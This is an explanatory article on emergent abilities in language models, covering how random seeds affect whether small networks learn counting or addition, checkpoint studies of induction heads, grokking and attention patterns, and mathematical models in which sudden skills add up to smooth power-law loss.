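| All four fail | 2.5% |
| All four succeed | 1.6% |

About 71% of the time, the researcher gets a single clean jump from 5% to 90%. Another team repeating the experiment could easily get an equally clean jump at a different model size.

A few extra seeds will often fail to show a researcher that a different outcome was possible. *DataDecide* (2025), an open collection of models with up to 1 billion parameters, has three seeds, which is more than most. But in this example, three runs at the smallest size would all have the same outcome 73% of the time, as would three runs at the largest size.

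### Thousands of networks that count and add

Zhao and colleagues looked for this pattern by training roughly 6,000 small networks of the type used in language models. Some learned to count from one number to another, for example writing 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 when given 5 and 9. Others learned to add long numbers, writing the answer from right to left and using markers that show which digits line up.

The researchers trained the networks on counts of up to 30 numbers or sums of up to 35 digits, then tested them on counts of 60 numbers or sums of 40 digits. A network can get a perfect score on examples like those it trained on without having learned a procedure that works for longer ones.

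The researchers varied model size by changing either the number of layers or the number of attention heads in each layer. Attention heads let a network draw on earlier tokens. At each size, they trained models from 250 random seeds for counting and 200 for addition.

At many sizes, the addition networks fell into two clusters, one with low accuracy and one with high. Each network's test contained 64,000 sums, so a small test can't explain the low cluster.

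As the networks grew, the most common score jumped from low to high at a certain size. The mean rose more gradually, as in the worked example, and so did the share of runs that got more than 20% of the sums right. Successful runs also scored higher in larger networks, an effect the example doesn't include.

Zhao and colleagues also drew scaling curves in the usual way, with one run at each size, using the same seed number along each curve. They ranked the curves by breakthroughness and linearity, the two measures from BIG-bench. On the counting task, the curve for seed 93 had the highest breakthroughness and jumped, while the curve for seed 205 had the highest linearity and climbed steadily, even though both used the same data and training settings.

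A curve jumps when one network is in the low cluster and the next larger network is in the high one. It looks smooth when successive networks are in the same cluster and that cluster gradually improves. These two seeds were the most extreme of 250, so they show that both shapes can occur but not how often each does.

Luck can also make a curve go down. When the researchers widened the four-layer counting networks, mean accuracy fell over part of the range before rising again. It fell because fewer runs succeeded, while the mean among runs with more than 50% accuracy kept rising. Something similar might explain why performance on the tasks Wei described gets worse over several model sizes and then rises sharply, although nobody has shown this.

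### The smallest network that can succeed

None of the smallest addition networks could handle the longer sums. Highly successful runs first appeared at three layers in networks with eight heads per layer, and at two heads per layer in networks with six layers. Zhao and colleagues call this size the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs at that size still failed, and success became the most common outcome only in larger networks.

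A cluster of high scores appeared as soon as the networks reached the minimum capacity, rather than forming gradually as the scores spread upwards and separated into two groups. To measure this, the researchers calculated how far the distribution of scores at each size was from the distribution at the largest size. The distance dropped sharply at the minimum capacity but changed only gradually around the size where the most common score jumped.

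A study that trains only one model at each size will usually miss the smallest size that can learn the task. If 5% of runs succeed at some size, a single run will fail 95% of the time, and the researcher may conclude that models of that size can't learn the task.

Some networks do seem too small to succeed, however lucky the training run. One-layer counting networks were nearly perfect at the lengths they had trained on, but none could count to the longer length at any width. This fits the argument that a problem with several dependent steps may require a minimum number of layers.

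The three-layer minimum for addition is less certain. Even if 200 runs all fail, the true success rate could be as high as about 1.5%. An appendix to the study also lists two-layer addition networks among those with the clearest split between clusters, which is hard to reconcile with that minimum.

### Checking the clusters with loss

Exact match could have exaggerated the gap between the clusters, since small differences in accuracy per digit compound over a 40-digit answer.

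To check this, Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with the largest loss on any token of the answer, averaged over the test:

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\max_i L_i(x)$$

Here *X* is the set of test questions, and *L*<sub>i</sub>(*x*) is the loss on token *i* of the right answer to question *x*, given the correct tokens before it. The metric uses the largest loss because one wrong token is enough to fail exact match, while an average over all tokens could hide it. Under this continuous metric, the addition networks still formed two clusters. For counting, the failed runs were more spread out but still formed a wide bump.

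The researchers also found clusters when they used the lowest probability that a network gave to any correct token. This evidence is weaker because probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, so runs can pile up at both ends. Suppose the log odds of the hardest digit follow a single bell curve across runs, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 4. About 29% of the runs would then have a probability below 0.1, and another 29% above 0.9. A histogram of the probabilities would show two clusters even though the log odds had only one. Loss is less prone to this problem because it has no upper limit, although good runs can still bunch near zero.

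### Eighty restarts of a language model

Zhao and colleagues started from two finished Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, because training a real language model from scratch hundreds of times would have been too expensive. They erased part of what each model had learned by giving random values to the last attention layer and to the output head, which turns the network's result into token probabilities. They then retrained the whole model on news text mixed with MMLU training questions, with 80 different random restarts for each mixture.

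When 5% of the data came from MMLU, most of the smaller models scored close to 0% on the exam. With 10%, they split into one cluster near 0% and another at 25% or above. With more than 20%, all 80 runs scored around 25% or higher.

A score of 0% is worse than guessing because those runs had not learned to give a valid answer letter. The split between runs therefore mainly reflects whether they learned the answer format. Some of the better runs had also recovered some knowledge of the subjects, but the experiment gives little evidence on whether gaining that knowledge depends on chance.

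With 10% MMLU data, the larger model scored around chance or better after every restart. Its scores split into clusters only at lower shares of MMLU data. This resembles the effect of size in the addition experiment, but the researchers trained the larger model for five passes through the data and the smaller one for two, so the extra training may have helped. The larger model also had only 20 restarts per mixture, not 80, according to an appendix.

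The clusters remained when the researchers measured loss on the exam instead of accuracy. For the smaller model with 10% MMLU data, they applied Hartigan's dip test, which measures the largest gap between the observed distribution and the closest distribution with a single peak. If the true distribution had only one peak, a gap this large would occur less than once in a thousand experiments. With 5% MMLU data, the failed runs formed clusters in loss that were not visible in accuracy.

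However, the distribution of training loss across the 80 runs had a single smooth peak. Models with similar training losses can therefore differ greatly in whether they have learned one particular skill.

In a third experiment, small networks learned to turn statements into questions. The correct rule is to move the main verb's "does" to the front, so "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" becomes "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" The training questions also fit a wrong rule, which is to move whichever "does" or "doesn't" comes first. The networks were also trained to copy other sentences unchanged, and these could favour the correct rule if they had clauses in the middle, like "who doesn't sing".

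When 90% of the copied sentences favoured the correct rule, the three-layer networks clustered around 70% accuracy. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they consistently followed the wrong rule. The larger networks were more likely to follow one rule consistently, but which rule they followed still depended on the random seed.

In this experiment, mean accuracy over 80 seeds also jumped, from near zero to about 80%, when the share of sentences favouring the correct rule reached 10%. So averaging over many runs doesn't always turn a jump into a gradual rise.

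### A real jump in a partly random place

A jump between two runs can reflect a real difference in what they learned, since these results don't show the single moving cluster that the measurement explanation predicts. But no fixed size makes every run succeed, so the size at which a jump appears depends partly on chance. The sizes in Wei and colleagues' catalogue may therefore partly reflect the particular models that developers happened to train. We can't tell whether a second 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 model would also have solved just 8% of the three-digit sums.

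Both explanations are partly right. The minimum capacity is a real threshold in size, as the fundamental explanation would predict. But testing too few runs can make a gradual change look abrupt, consistent with the measurement explanation. The gradual change is in the chance of getting a model with the skill, which is of little help to someone who trains one very large model and needs to know what that model can do. In a summary for general readers, Zhao and colleagues warn against using a single model to judge what models of that size can do.

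### How much luck is left in larger models?

In the largest repeated experiment on ordinary language models, reported in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their starting parameters. The standard deviation of the models' scores ranged from about 0.2 to 2.2 percentage points across the tests, far too small for some models to have done well on a test that the others failed.

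But the ten runs stopped after 210 billion tokens, when the 7-billion-parameter models still scored about 26% on MMLU with answer letters. The researchers also trained a single 13-billion-parameter model for longer, and its accuracy on MMLU and the probability it gave the correct answer both jumped at around 800 billion tokens. They had no other seeds to compare at that point. None of the ten smaller models had reached the jump, so the small differences between them can't show whether the random seed affects when it happens.

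Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, reports differences of 2 to 4% between models that varied in their random starting values or data order. The models had 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens. They could only guess on simple two-step problems, such as working out a person's birth year after being told that it is the same as someone else's. When every run lacks a skill, comparing runs can't show whether randomness will matter later. Allen-Zhu also argues that training becomes especially sensitive to randomness when the data contains easy and hard problems but too few of intermediate difficulty. If so, the effect of randomness depends on the training data as well as on model size.

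In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to estimate the variation between training runs with less compute than repeating them takes. They trained twenty models with about 1 billion parameters, ten with different starting values and ten with different data orders. Tests whose scores varied a lot between these runs also tended to vary a lot between the last few checkpoints of a single run, so they recommend measuring the variation between checkpoints instead. This works for ordinary noise but could miss a split between two clusters of scores. A run that has failed to learn a skill may score 5% at every checkpoint, even if a run with another seed would have scored 90%.

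Average test scores can also hide differences between seeds. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, with only two outliers identified among the 50 runs, both of which had sudden spikes in training loss. But models trained with different seeds agreed only moderately on individual answers, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

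Models can therefore get similar total scores while answering different questions correctly. If each run had an independent 50% chance of learning to answer each of 1,000 questions, total scores would have a standard deviation of only 1.6 percentage points. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* is the closest thing to a reply to Zhao and colleagues, and it supports their view by showing that individual skills appear at random times, or never, in these same Pythia models.

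Other evidence suggests that luck matters less in some cases. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token probabilities from five seeds of each Pythia model. Late in training, predictions became more alike again across seeds of the larger models, but not of the smallest ones. Predictions of rare words, however, ended up less alike than they had been before training. If this continues in larger models, luck might matter less for common material but still affect unusual skills. The comparison included no models above 410 million parameters.

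Some changes also happen at nearly the same time in every run. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) examines when networks form a mechanism for continuing patterns that appeared earlier in the text. In each of six training setups, the mechanism formed at nearly the same time across three seeds. Three seeds are too few to rule out a rare late run, but the result suggests that the timing of an abrupt change need not be random.

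Repeating Zhao and colleagues' experiment with a leading company's largest models would be very expensive. Heineman and colleagues used about 23,000 GPU hours for their twenty runs, or about 1,150 per run. If the number of training tokens grows in proportion to the number of parameters, a model 70 times as large needs about 4,900 times the computation. At the same efficiency, one run would take about 5.6 million GPU hours, and 200 runs with different seeds would take more than a billion.

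## Looking inside the network when an ability appears

Training the same large model hundreds of times costs too much, but a single run produces many models because developers save copies of the network, called checkpoints, as it trains. Researchers can test each checkpoint and record the probability it gives to the right answer. If the answer is one token long, a jump in that probability between two checkpoints can't come from all-or-nothing scoring or compounding errors. Researchers can then compare the two networks to find the part that changed. They can remove that part to see whether the skill disappears, or install it earlier in training to see whether the skill appears sooner.

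### Training time is not scale

The 2022 catalogue compares finished models of different sizes, whereas a training curve follows one model of fixed size. A jump in a training curve therefore doesn't show that larger models can do something smaller ones can't. If every model learned a skill abruptly after 5 billion tokens, whatever its size, a chart of finished models would show no jump.

A sudden jump during training can also appear as a jump across model sizes if smaller models learn the skill later. Suppose a small model learns a skill after 400 billion tokens, a medium one after 200 billion and a large one after 100 billion. If all three train on 300 billion tokens, as the GPT-3 models did, only the small one lacks the skill, so the jump appears between small and medium. It would appear between medium and large if they trained on 150 billion tokens, and disappear if they trained on 500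 billion. If the point at which a model learns the skill also varies from run to run, the size at which the jump appears varies too.

### Induction heads

The best-known mechanism that forms abruptly lets a model continue patterns from earlier in a text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied it in 34 transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Suppose a text contains token A followed by token B, and later A appears again. A previous-token head has already added to each token some information about the token before it, so B's representation includes the fact that it followed A. At the second A, an induction head in a later layer uses this information to attend to B and raises the probability that B comes next. This works for any A and B, so it doesn't depend on memorised phrases.

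To measure how much a model benefits from earlier text, Olsson and colleagues compared its loss on the 500th token of a passage with its loss on the 50th. Early in training, the gap was less than 0.15. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, it grew to roughly 0.4 and stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window. The change also caused a bump in the overall training loss. Learning arithmetic would hardly affect that loss, because it is averaged over so many tokens. On the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter book, the models became much better at completing "Dursleys" when the name recurred. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs".

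Loss is a continuous metric, so harsh scoring did not cause this jump. It is not a jump over scale either, since the gap ended up at about 0.4 in models of many sizes. Single-layer models were the exception. They never formed induction heads, because the mechanism needs one head to build on the output of another. This is a real size threshold, but it lies between one layer and two, far below the size of any model in the 2022 catalogue.

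Olsson and colleagues also tested whether the heads cause the improvement. In a transformer, each token has a "key", which determines how strongly other tokens attend to it. They let each head blend the key of token *j* with the key of the token before it:

$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Training sets the share σ(*α*), which lies between 0 and 1. The blend replaces the previous-token head, so induction needs only one layer. With this change, one-layer models learned to use earlier text, and deeper models learned to do so sooner. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads after training eliminated almost all of the benefit of using earlier text.

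For the largest models, the evidence is only correlational and comes from 15 checkpoints. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that the models might be learning to combine layers in general at this point in training, which would produce induction heads and other mechanisms together.

A sharp change in the whole network also doesn't require a sharp change in any one head. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied how induction heads form in a controlled setting. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, many heads developed the behaviour gradually, and their combined effect produced the sharp transition.

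In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) used a simplified task and network and found that the time until an induction head forms grows with the square of the context length. Doubling the context length would therefore quadruple that time. If similar rules hold for other mechanisms, researchers could predict when abrupt changes will happen.

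### Progress that loss does not show

Sometimes a continuous metric stays as flat as accuracy. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks on strings of *n* values, each +1 or −1. The right answer was the product of *k* of the values, but the networks had to discover which ones. With *n* = 50 and *k* = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets. A network that multiplies two of the right values and one wrong one does no better than chance, so knowing only part of the set doesn't improve its score.

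In most of the networks, loss and accuracy hardly moved for a long time, and then the error fell rapidly. The evidence suggests that the networks were not finding the right set by random search, although the curves look that way. Random search would sometimes succeed almost immediately, and none of a million runs did. The time to success also depended much more on a network's starting parameters than on which examples it was trained on.

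Barak and colleagues found steady progress in the parameters instead. During the plateau, the largest change in any parameter since the start of training kept growing, as training gradually strengthened the connections to the right values. For an idealised network, they proved that the error stays at 49% or higher for nearly all of training, where guessing gives 50%, so the outputs look useless until shortly before the network solves the problem.

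They also varied the width of the networks. The skill arrives abruptly in training, and wider networks learned it sooner, but beyond a certain width, extra width made little difference.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out what a network was doing during such a plateau. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, where the count returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The network soon solved all the sums it was trained on, which were 30% of the 12,769 possible. It failed on the others until around 10,000 passes through the training data, when it suddenly began to solve those too. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

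The trained network adds by rotation. It turns each number into angles on a circle, combines the angles of *a* and *b*, and scores each possible answer *c* by a weighted sum of terms

$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right)$$

for five values of *k*: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Every term reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer. One value of *k* would not separate the candidates well. With *k* = 14, an answer that is off by 8 still scores 0.998. But if all five terms have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the one that is off by 8 scores about 1.4.

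Once Nanda and colleagues knew the network's method, they could measure how far it had developed at earlier checkpoints. They defined two progress measures. Restricted loss is the network's loss after removing everything from its outputs except the components at those five frequencies. Excluded loss is its loss on the training sums after removing only those components.

| Phase | Epochs | Loss on unseen sums | Progress measures |
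|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | Restricted loss stays high; excluded loss falls, because memorised answers don't depend on rotation |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Still high | Restricted loss starts to fall; excluded loss rises, because the network relies more and more on rotation |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Restricted loss keeps falling; excluded loss levels off |

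The sudden success came during cleanup, after the rotation method had formed. Weight decay, which constantly pushes parameters towards smaller values during training, removed the memorised answers once the rotation method made them unnecessary.

This supports the measurement explanation, but in a different form from the one Schaeffer and colleagues gave. They proposed replacing accuracy with a continuous metric. Here the loss on unseen sums was continuous but still showed no sign of the coming change, while measures of the network's internal workings did.

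Nanda and colleagues needed the finished network to define those measures, and they acknowledge that they could not have used the measures to predict when the jump would come. They also trained the network differently from a language model, making thousands of passes through a few thousand sums. When they supplied enough training data, the delay between learning the training sums and solving unseen ones disappeared, although the losses on both sets of sums still dropped sharply.

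### Attention to grammar

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) found an internal change that came before a skill in a model trained on ordinary text. They trained versions of BERT, a language model that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. Some of its attention heads learn to link grammatically connected words, such as a verb and its object. The researchers measured how accurately the heads' attention recovered these links.

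In runs with three different seeds, this accuracy rose sharply at a consistent point, as the loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps. Shortly afterwards, the models became much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The breaks remained when the researchers used continuous metrics. They placed each break where the slope increased most. This method finds a break on any curve, even a smooth one, so the evidence for a sudden change has to come from the shape of the curves.

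To test whether attention between grammatically connected words causes the jump in grammatical ability, the researchers added a penalty for it to the training loss. With the penalty on throughout training, the model did not develop this attention pattern, and its grammatical ability never jumped. This is better evidence than removing attention heads from a finished model, because a finished model may depend on heads it could have learned to do without. But the penalty also made the model worse at predicting words in general, so its effect was not limited to grammar.

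The heads also had a drawback. When the researchers applied the penalty only for the first 3,000 steps, the model later did better than one trained normally, though the advantage faded with longer training. Chen and colleagues suggest that attention to grammar competes with another useful strategy, which the model learns better if grammar comes later. The timing of an abrupt change can therefore depend on what else the model is learning.

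### Giving an earlier checkpoint later attention patterns

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, by Vatsal Baherwani and colleagues at New York University, contains the most direct test of what changes inside a network when its performance jumps. They used the 50 Pythia runs described in the previous section. Each run has 154 checkpoints, one every 1,000 steps for most of training.

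The models had four tasks, each with a one-token answer:

- **Copying:** after a string and most of its repetition, supply the last token.
- **Repetition of a word:** complete "atten-" with "tion" after the same word has appeared earlier.
- **Pattern completion:** give the next entry of a numbered list.
- **Indirect object:** complete a sentence such as "John and Mary went out, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

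They dated a skill's arrival to the first checkpoint at which the right token was the most probable one. That criterion has a cutoff, but the probability itself also stayed very low until the previous checkpoint and then rose steeply by this one.

To find out what had changed, the researchers ran the later checkpoint on the prompt and recorded how each attention head distributed its attention. They then ran the earlier checkpoint on the same prompt, forcing one head at a time to use the later pattern, and ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the right answer. When they transferred the patterns of the top 16 heads together, the earlier checkpoint, which had failed the task, achieved most of the later one's performance.

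So the rest of the earlier network could already do most of the computation for these tasks once it attended to the right tokens. In the copying task, two of the heads went from attending almost uniformly to showing the previous-token and copying patterns that make up induction. In the indirect-object task, one head moved most of its attention from "John" to "Mary".

Newer causal work suggests that the parts of the indirect-object skill develop at different times. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) investigates why performance on this task falls below chance for part of training. At the low point, the network already promotes the repeated name, "John", but the computation that later suppresses it is still weak. One part of the eventual mechanism can therefore lower the score until another part is strong enough. This is another possible reason for the dips that Wei reported before some sharp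 rises.

Baherwani and colleagues also found that larger models learned the skills earlier in training, on average, and that more of them learned the skills at all. Models with 160 or 410 million parameters learned the copying task in every run, but some smaller models never did.

Experiments on artificial data suggest why size helps. In one task, a model received 16 bits and had to produce 16 more. Each output bit depended on whether three of the input bits contained an odd or even number of ones. This is Barak's problem with 16 answers to find at once. The loss fell in steps, one for each output bit the model learned. When the researchers biased the attention heads towards the correct bits, the steps disappeared and the model learned almost immediately, so the hard part was finding which bits to attend to.

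On this task, the effect of making a model larger depended on whether it gained heads or layers. Models with more heads did better, perhaps because each head is another chance for the right pattern to form during training. Extra layers did not help, and models with 8 or 12 layers failed to learn the task in 10,000 steps.

### How abrupt were the Pythia jumps?

A thousand steps of Pythia training cover about 2 billion tokens, so a rise spread over a billion tokens would look instantaneous in checkpoints taken a thousand steps apart. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026), which studied three models of about a billion parameters, has the same problem. Most of the attention circuit it examined was identifiable after only 0.3 to 2% of training, but with ten checkpoints per model, it could have missed when and how quickly each part formed.

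Plotting probability can also hide early progress. If the probability of the right token rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, the curve still looks flat at zero, although the loss has fallen by half. The jump from there to 50% lowers the loss by slightly less than that. Plotting the loss on the right token at the same checkpoints would show whether the models had been improving before the jump.

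Most of the analysis also uses one prompt per task. When Baherwani and colleagues tried several copying prompts, the same model learned to complete them at different times, so an average over many prompts would rise more gradually. The prompts shared some of the mechanism. In seven runs of the largest model, the sets of 16 heads for different prompts overlapped by 23% on average, compared with about 5% for heads chosen at random, but in one run the overlap was only 7%.

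The 16 heads were also chosen because they helped most on the same prompt used to test them, which may exaggerate their importance. Transferring patterns for heads chosen on other prompts would be a stricter test. Still, sudden changes also occur beyond these few prompts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a study of a million individual tokens over five training runs, in which the loss on some tokens rose or fell suddenly at similar points in every run.

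### A jump in the statistics of generated text

Some researchers have reported phase transitions without looking inside the network. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare-like text one character at a time. Across five seeds, the loss fell smoothly, but the text changed between epochs 230 and 250. The average length of correctly spelled words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the variety of misspelled words peaked and then fell sharply.

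They argue that a scoring artefact is unlikely because several continuous measures changed together. But a word counted as correct only if all of it matched a word in the training text, so small gains per character could compound into a jump. The measures are not as independent as they seem, either. Their main one, the index of dispersion, is the variance of the number of correct words in a 21-word window divided by its mean. If each word is correct with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

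$$D = \frac{21\,p\,(1-p)}{21\,p} = 1-p$$

For incorrect words, the same calculation gives *D* = *p*. As spelling improves, the index must fall below 1 for correct words and rise towards 1 for incorrect words. Hong and Hong observed this pattern and took it as a sign of reorganisation, but it could just reflect the share of correct words, so whether anything changed abruptly inside the network remains open.

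### Abrupt mechanisms and early warnings

The studies of networks' internal workings support both explanations, often in the same experiment.

| Case | For an abrupt change in the network | For a warning from better measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | They form in a short window, with a bump in the loss. | In a controlled setting, individual heads develop gradually. |
| Finding the right values to multiply | Loss and accuracy both stay flat and then change rapidly. | The parameters move steadily throughout. |
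| Addition modulo 113 | Loss on unseen sums drops suddenly. | The rotation method grows for thousands of epochs beforehand. |
| Grammar in BERT | Attention to grammatical links shoots up. | It does so shortly before the grammar scores. |
| Skills in Pythia models | Probability and attention patterns change between neighbouring checkpoints. | The earlier checkpoint can already do most of the task if it has the right attention patterns. |

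The left-hand column gives evidence that some jumps remain under a continuous metric, and the right-hand column that a weaker model can contain signs of what is coming. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes how both can be true. A model may gradually learn several things that a skill requires, then combine them into a new circuit, which makes the score jump.

Such a warning is easier to find afterwards than to give in advance. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that nearly all the evidence comes from researchers who studied a finished mechanism and then looked for traces of it in earlier checkpoints. For example, transferring attention patterns into an earlier Pythia model requires the later model.

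Once researchers understand a mechanism, they can look for it in models that are still being trained. They can already test any new network for induction heads or for attention to grammar. But to get a warning of a dangerous skill that no model has yet shown, they would have to know which parts the skill needs without a working example to study.

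## Mathematical models in which sharp skills add up to a smooth loss

A Pythia model can go from giving the right token almost no probability to favouring it within a thousand training steps, while its average loss hardly changes. Ganguli and colleagues' comparison with the weather makes this plausible, but it doesn't explain why the average loss follows a power law. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes an explanation in which a network learns everything in sudden steps.

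### Many small steps

Michaud and colleagues assume that predicting text draws on a long list of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. A network either has a quantum or lacks it. Some quanta help with far more text than others, and a network learns the most useful ones first. The last assumption is that their use follows a power law, so that the *k*-th quantum on the list helps to predict a randomly chosen token with probability

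$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

Here *α* is positive, and ζ(*α*+1) is the sum of *k*<sup>−(α+1)</sup> over all *k*, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose that each token depends on a single quantum, and that its loss is *b* before the network learns that quantum and *a* afterwards. A network with the first *n* quanta then has an average loss of

$$L_n = a + (b-a)\sum_{k>n} p_k \;\approx\; a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}$$

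The approximation replaces the sum with an integral. The loss above the floor *a* is a power law in *n*, even though the loss on every single token falls in one step. With an *α* of 0.5, the numbers are:

| Quanta learned | Avoidable loss remaining | Share of the remainder that the next quantum removes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.7% | 22% |
| 10 | 23.6% | 4.4% |
| 100 | 7.6% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 2.4% | 0.05% |

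Each tenfold increase in the number of quanta divides the avoidable loss by a factor that approaches the square root of ten, about 3.2. The 1,001st quantum changes the loss on the tokens that depend on it as much as the second one did, but it removes only one part in 2,000 of the remaining avoidable loss, which is too little to see on a chart of average loss.

Two further assumptions relate the number of quanta learned, *n*, to scale. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, *n* grows in proportion to model size *N*, and the avoidable loss falls as *N*<sup>−α</sup>. If a network needs a fixed number of examples to learn each quantum, *n* grows with the number of training examples *D* as *D*<sup>1/(α+1)</sup>, and the avoidable loss falls as *D*<sup>−α/(α+1)</sup>.

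In this model, skills arrive suddenly, but anyone who knew how often a skill helps with prediction could calculate when it would arrive. With an *α* of 0.5, a quantum ten times further down the list needs about 32 times as much data. The model also provides a possible explanation for the BIG-bench curves, in which a task's score would rise gradually if its quanta lay far apart on the list, and jump if the task needed only one quantum or several close together.

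### Five hundred parity problems

Michaud and colleagues tested whether networks can learn in this way by combining 500 versions of the parity problem that Barak and colleagues had studied. Each input has 100 bits and a marker showing which version applies. The network has to determine whether three particular bits, different for each version, contain an odd or even number of ones. With *α* set to 0.4, the most common version appears about 6,000 times as often as the rarest.

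The networks had one hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons. With more neurons or more training data, they learned more versions, roughly from most to least frequent. The loss on each version fell abruptly, while the average loss approximately followed a power law.

The exponents did not all match the theory. For the number of training steps, the theory predicts an exponent of 0.4/1.4, or 0.29, but the measured exponent was about 0.45, because the rarer versions took less extra training than expected. The results were noisier for model size than for data. Michaud and colleagues suspect that a network's starting parameters influence which versions it learns, which would fit the differences between seeds that Zhao and colleagues found.

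### Single tokens in real models

Real text isn't labeled with the skill needed to predict each token, so Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of seven Pythia models on each of about 10 million tokens. Across the six smaller models, the average loss fell as a power law in size with an exponent of 0.083. The largest model broke the trend, and they left it out of the fit. If that exponent is *α*, halving the avoidable loss takes about 4,200 times as many quanta.

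On some tokens, the loss dropped at one model size, but on most it improved at several. Michaud and colleagues borrow terms from genetics and call the first kind of token monogenic, because one quantum would account for the change, and the second kind polygenic. Predicting the next word in a conversation between two physicists might require grammar, some physics and a record of what each speaker has said. If predicting a token takes five quanta and each lowers the loss by 0.6, the loss falls from 3 to 0 in five steps, which look like a slope when there are only seven models.

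The hypothesis is hard to refute with such curves, because a sharp drop counts as one quantum and a gradual decline as several, so almost any falling curve fits. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that labeling curves this way presupposes the hypothesis. They also had only one run at each model size, so some of the sharp drops may be noise between runs.

A firmer prediction is that, with an *α* of 0.083, how often the network uses the *k*th quantum should fall as *k*<sup>−1.083</sup>. To look for quanta, the researchers took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model already predicted well and worked out how training on each one would change the model's parameters. They grouped tokens that called for similar changes. In one group, for instance, each token was the next number in a sequence that went up by one.

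The sizes of the groups fell with an exponent of about 1.24. Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with 1.083, but also with very different values. An uncertainty of 0.2 would put *α* anywhere between 0.04 and 0.44. Halving the avoidable loss would take more than 30 million times as many quanta at the low end of that range, and five times as many at the high end. When they tried the method on the parity problems, where the true exponent was 1.4, it gave about 1.1.

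### A version with an exact solution

The quantization model assumes that a network acquires each skill in one step. In *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) instead derived the shape of the step from the training process, again using parity problems whose frequencies follow a power law.

Their model starts with a ready-made function for each problem, which gives the right parity for that problem's inputs and zero for all others. Since no input belongs to two problems, the skills can't interfere with each other. The model only has to learn how strongly to use each function. That strength, *R*<sub>k</sub>, is the product of two parameters, and its target is *S*. If training adjusts the parameters in very small steps, then

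$$\frac{R_k(T)}{S} = \frac{1}{1+\left(\dfrac{S}{R_k(0)}-1\right)e^{-2\eta\, p_k S\,T}}$$

where *T* is training time, *η* is the learning rate and *R*<sub>k</sub>(0) is the strength at the start.

This is a continuous S-shaped curve. It begins flat because each parameter grows at a rate proportional to the other, so while both are small, neither grows much. How abrupt the curve looks depends on the skill's starting strength. With time measured in units of 1/(2*ηp*<sub>k</sub>*S*), a skill that starts at 1% of its target climbs from 10% to 90% between times 2.4 and 6.8. One that starts at a millionth of its target makes the same climb between times 11.6 and 16.0. Both climbs take 4.4 units, but the second looks more abrupt because it follows a much longer wait.

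Frequency only multiplies time in the formula, so a skill that is half as common follows the same curve at half the speed. Adding up the skills gives the same exponents for size and data as the quantization model. Nam and colleagues also derived an exponent for computation, which they define as *C* = *NT*. The best use of a given amount of computation is to train just long enough to learn the *N*-th skill, which takes time proportional to *N*<sup>α+1</sup>. *C* therefore grows as *N*<sup>α+2</sup>, and the loss falls as *C*<sup>−α/(α+2)</sup>.

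An ordinary network has to learn the parity functions during training, so Nam and colleagues trained two-layer networks on a single problem and fitted one constant each for time, data and size. These networks learned about 22 times more slowly than the model with ready-made functions, and each skill required about 800 examples and four hidden neurons. They then used these constants to predict when networks would learn five problems together, with an *α* of 0.6. At 800 examples per skill, a network needs about 1,350 training examples across all five problems to learn the most common one, and about 17,700 to learn the fifth.

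The predictions of when each skill would appear were about right, but the real networks took longer than predicted to perfect a skill, because different neurons learned their share of it at different speeds. Results also varied a good deal when the researchers changed the network's size, since some runs used neurons for a rare problem before a common one. A small transformer also learned its five problems at times that followed the predicted power law.

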